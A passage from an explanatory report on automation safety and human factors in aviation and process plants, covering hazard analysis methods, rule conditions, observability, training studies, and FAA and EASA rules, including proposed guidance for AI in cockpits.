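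This result is impressive, but the test favoured STPA. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that incident. They also seem to have included Thomas, the handbook's co-author. A fairer test would use plants chosen without regard to what HAZOP had missed and count the hazards that only HAZOP found.

STPA also depends on what the analysts know. A reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded in 2014 after a liquid called ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets inside. According to Leveson, everyone believed this reaction was impossible. Scientists had once shown that it couldn't happen, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Analysts who shared the belief could have followed every step of STPA and still left out the reaction.

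### Adding conditions to a rule

Adding a condition is the obvious repair when analysts find a harmful case, but it can fix that case and create another, as in the train door example.

| Rule for opening the doors | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If the train has stopped at a platform | | Passengers are trapped when a fire stops the train in a tunnel |
| Also if the train has stopped anywhere and the fire alarm is on | The fire in the tunnel | A false alarm opens the doors on a high bridge |
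| But never on a bridge | The false alarm on the bridge | Passengers are trapped by a real fire on the bridge |

Each rule is safer than the one before if fires and false alarms on bridges are rare enough. But the last rule needs four facts instead of two, and each fact comes from a signal that can be wrong. Each added yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of contexts, from 4 with two facts to 16 with four and 1,024 with ten. A driver whose doors stay shut has more possible reasons to consider and may have little time to do so.

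Conditions can also interfere with each other. At Moerdijk, an automatic protection closed the gas discharge system to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. Closing it was sensible in itself, but it also trapped the gas building up in the reactor, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control. Leveson points out that the protections worked as their designers intended.

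Even a safeguard against software errors can add errors. In flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, all the software problems came from the extra system that managed the two versions. The much simpler control software worked perfectly.

The redesigned MCAS has more conditions than the original, and they were worth adding because the old rule could crash the aircraft. But MCAS now stays off if its two sensors disagree, so pilots have to know that it may be unavailable. A limit that applies in every context is often easier to understand than another exception. Where a designer needs an exception, the display should show the operator which condition is stopping the action, and analysts should review the contexts again.

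### Automation that people can see and redirect

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, set two requirements for automation that works with people. *Observability* means people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, in relation to the state of the process. *Directability* means they can redirect it easily when they see a need to.

Operators need both to recognize that they must intervene and to be able to do so. At San Francisco the pilots could have restored thrust at any moment by pushing the levers forward, but they didn't see that they had to. At Nagoya the captain knew go-around mode was on and told the first officer to cancel it, but the crew did not manage to.

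Mumaw breaks observability down further by listing what the interface of an aircraft's automation should convey, and adds to the list how to intervene. The messages below are invented, but each might have helped in a situation described earlier.

| What the interface should convey | A possible message |
|---|---|
| The state of the automation | San Francisco: "Autothrottle is not controlling speed" |
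| Its current target | San Francisco: "Climbing to 3,000 feet" |
| Limits on reaching the target | A climb in vertical speed mode: "Engines cannot sustain this rate" |
| Whether it is close to a boundary | Perm: "Autopilot near its limit for holding the wings level" |
| Whether its data are valid | Air France 447: "Airspeed unreliable" |
| Whether its behaviour makes sense for the flight | Amsterdam: "Landing thrust selected far above the runway" |
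| How to intervene | Nagoya: "Autopilot is opposing you; disconnect it" |

The list is a good test of a design, but these messages are easier to write after an accident than before. The message for Amsterdam requires software that can recognise an unreasonable thrust setting, and such software could also block that setting. More messages can also hide the important one, and the Air France crew already had a long series of them.

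*Transparency* refers to displays that show how automation works or why it acts. Experiments on transparency have had mixed results. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) concluded that it could be a powerful remedy for hidden component-level automation, such as a controller that moves a single valve. They advised caution about extending the principle to automation that behaves more like an agent, such as a system that carries out a whole procedure.

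One likely reason for the difference is that a valve's position is a simple fact that an operator can check against the flow through the pipe. The reasons behind an agent's plan take longer to read, and the operator has to judge whether they are good. Skraaning and Jamieson have since complained that researchers often use "transparency" vaguely and are too enthusiastic about it. The complaint is fair, because an experiment on valve displays is weak evidence of whether a paragraph of explanation would help a doctor.

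The medical experiments described earlier suggest that people may benefit more from knowing when to doubt a machine than from knowing why it gave its advice. The comparison is tentative because the experiments used different tasks and different people.

Transparency can be useful even if it doesn't help the operator at the time. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, argue that when automation fails, plant owners and regulators must also be able to trace what it did. A record of which condition triggered an action would help investigators tell a false reading from a faulty rule.

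### Training

Airlines can have pilots fly by hand more often, practise surprises and learn more about modes. The evidence is best for practising surprises.

#### Flying by hand

Flying by hand more often should slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precise landing approach by hand in a simulator. First officers on short routes, who land often, flew more accurately than captains on long routes, who land rarely. This fits the idea that practice preserves skill, but the study compared existing groups, and the captains were also older and had finished their basic training longer ago.

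Hand flying may also give pilots practice in the wrong skills. In the simulator test by Casner and colleagues described earlier, pilots had mostly kept their handling skills but had trouble tracking their position and recognising a failed instrument. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps following the flight director's bars practises neither of these. Switching off the flight director and the map display on a quiet flight would be better practice, though it would mean more work for both pilots.

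#### Practising surprises

Airlines have traditionally tested pilots on a fixed set of emergencies that the pilots expect. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) describes a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots faced some of these emergencies. The pilots responded well when an event came in the familiar way. When the same kind of event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. A good score on a predictable test is therefore weak evidence of how someone will respond to a real emergency.

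Varied, unpredictable training seems to help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise handling faults that made an unfamiliar aircraft hard to control. Ten practised with predictable faults, and the other ten practised with the same faults presented unpredictably and in varied ways. The second group took longer to identify the faults during practice but did better in a later surprise test that required the same knowledge. The experiment was small, and it tested pilots soon after training, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for years. It is still a strong argument against judging a course by how smoothly practice goes.

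Training can also expose people to failures of the automation itself. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. This suggests that experiencing a failure is more effective than reading a warning in a manual. Even so, those who had seen the aid fail did not check everything they needed to.

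#### Learning how modes behave

The case for teaching pilots about automation modes is strong, since many could not explain common automation surprises and flying experience did not predict who could. But this doesn't prove that a course would prevent accidents. The pilot flying at San Francisco had learned about the autothrottle from an instructor who called its behaviour an anomaly, so more of the same teaching would have done little good.

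The emphasis of a training course may matter as much as its length. Skraaning and Jamieson cite research on drivers by DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), which suggests that people may understand a system better if training focuses on their own responsibilities instead of the system's limitations. One possible reason is that a rule such as "you are always responsible for the speed" covers cases that a list of limitations would miss. Whether this applies to professional pilots is an open question.

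Skraaning and Jamieson also question whether procedure-based training, the norm in nuclear plants, prepares crews for systemic failures, such as automation that hides a broken part or runs outside its design conditions. These failures may require crews to solve problems that no procedure covers. But simulator time is limited, and the procedures cover the emergencies that designers consider most likely.

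### Rules and guidance for aviation

Aviation regulators have written several of these remedies into rules or advice, with different degrees of force.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Certification rule 25.1302, on pilot error | In force, in the United States since 2013 |
| FAA guidance on managing the flight path | Final since November 2022, but only advisory |
| US law on aircraft certification | In force since December 2020 |
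| European specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025; still awaiting the regulator's replies to comments in September 2026 |
| European concept paper on AI, third issue | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed in August |

#### The certification rule on pilot error

Rule 25.1302 requires cockpit equipment to be predictable and unambiguous in any behavior that matters to the crew's work, and to let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots acting in good faith manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. These requirements are close to observability and directability. The FAA had certified the Boeing 777 and 737-800 long before it adopted the rule, so the rule did not shape the automation involved in the crashes at San Francisco and Amsterdam.

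The rule excludes skill errors in manual flying. FAA (2022) reports a committee's recommendation to consider including such errors when assessing human performance, and to test designs against multiple failures and the skills crews can be expected to have. The agency replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards. The word "reasonably" also leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement, so the rule could have helped with HOLD only if Boeing had accepted that an experienced pilot could misunderstand it.

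#### The flight path guidance

In early 2022 the FAA was drafting advice for airlines because crews still had trouble managing automation. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reports that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying and many changes to training and procedures. The final circular, *Flightpath Management*, is advisory, so airlines can choose how much of it to adopt. Its effect depends on how many crews get the extra practice.

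#### Assumptions about how pilots respond

Congress passed the 2020 law after the 737 MAX accidents. Boeing had wrongly assumed that crews would recognise an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser. The law covers airliners with 30 or more seats and comparable cargo aircraft. It allows the FAA to accept assumptions about pilots' responses only if those assumptions are based on test data, analysis or another technical validation, and take account of the consensus among human factors experts about realistic response times.

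This is a clear improvement on relying on a manufacturer's judgement, but a realistic average response time is not enough. If the average crew responds in four seconds but one in 20 takes 15, a design that needs a response within ten seconds will fail with about one crew in 20. Tests also have to include several alarms at once, as on the Lion Air flight, and pilots who don't know what is coming. A design that needs no quick response is safer still, and the FAA applied this principle to the redesigned stabiliser controls.

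Putting the law into practice has taken time. The law also required the FAA to review and update its guidance on human factors in the cockpit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In February 2021, the FAA's *Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities Related to ACSA Act* listed a review of research on response times to alerts as just starting. GAMA (2023), a manufacturers' association, later drew up recommendations on twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests. The choice of pilots matters because a company's test pilots know its aircraft far better than most of the people who will fly them.

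#### European guidance on AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention during operation (Level 3). It warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Boeing's assumption about MCAS would have been hard to justify by that standard.

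The proposed specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. One system on display at the agency's September conference is meant to help a crew organise information and compare options. Its maker promises that the crew can trace its reasoning and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". In the experiments on automation bias, people who kept the final decision still followed many bad instructions, which is a reason to test that promise by having the system give wrong advice.

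The concept paper also explores Level 3 systems, which EASA says could allow operations with the human user elsewhere or absent. Better displays and pilot training can do little for an aircraft that nobody is watching, so its designers would have to identify the harmful contexts beforehand or build a system that can detect them in flight.
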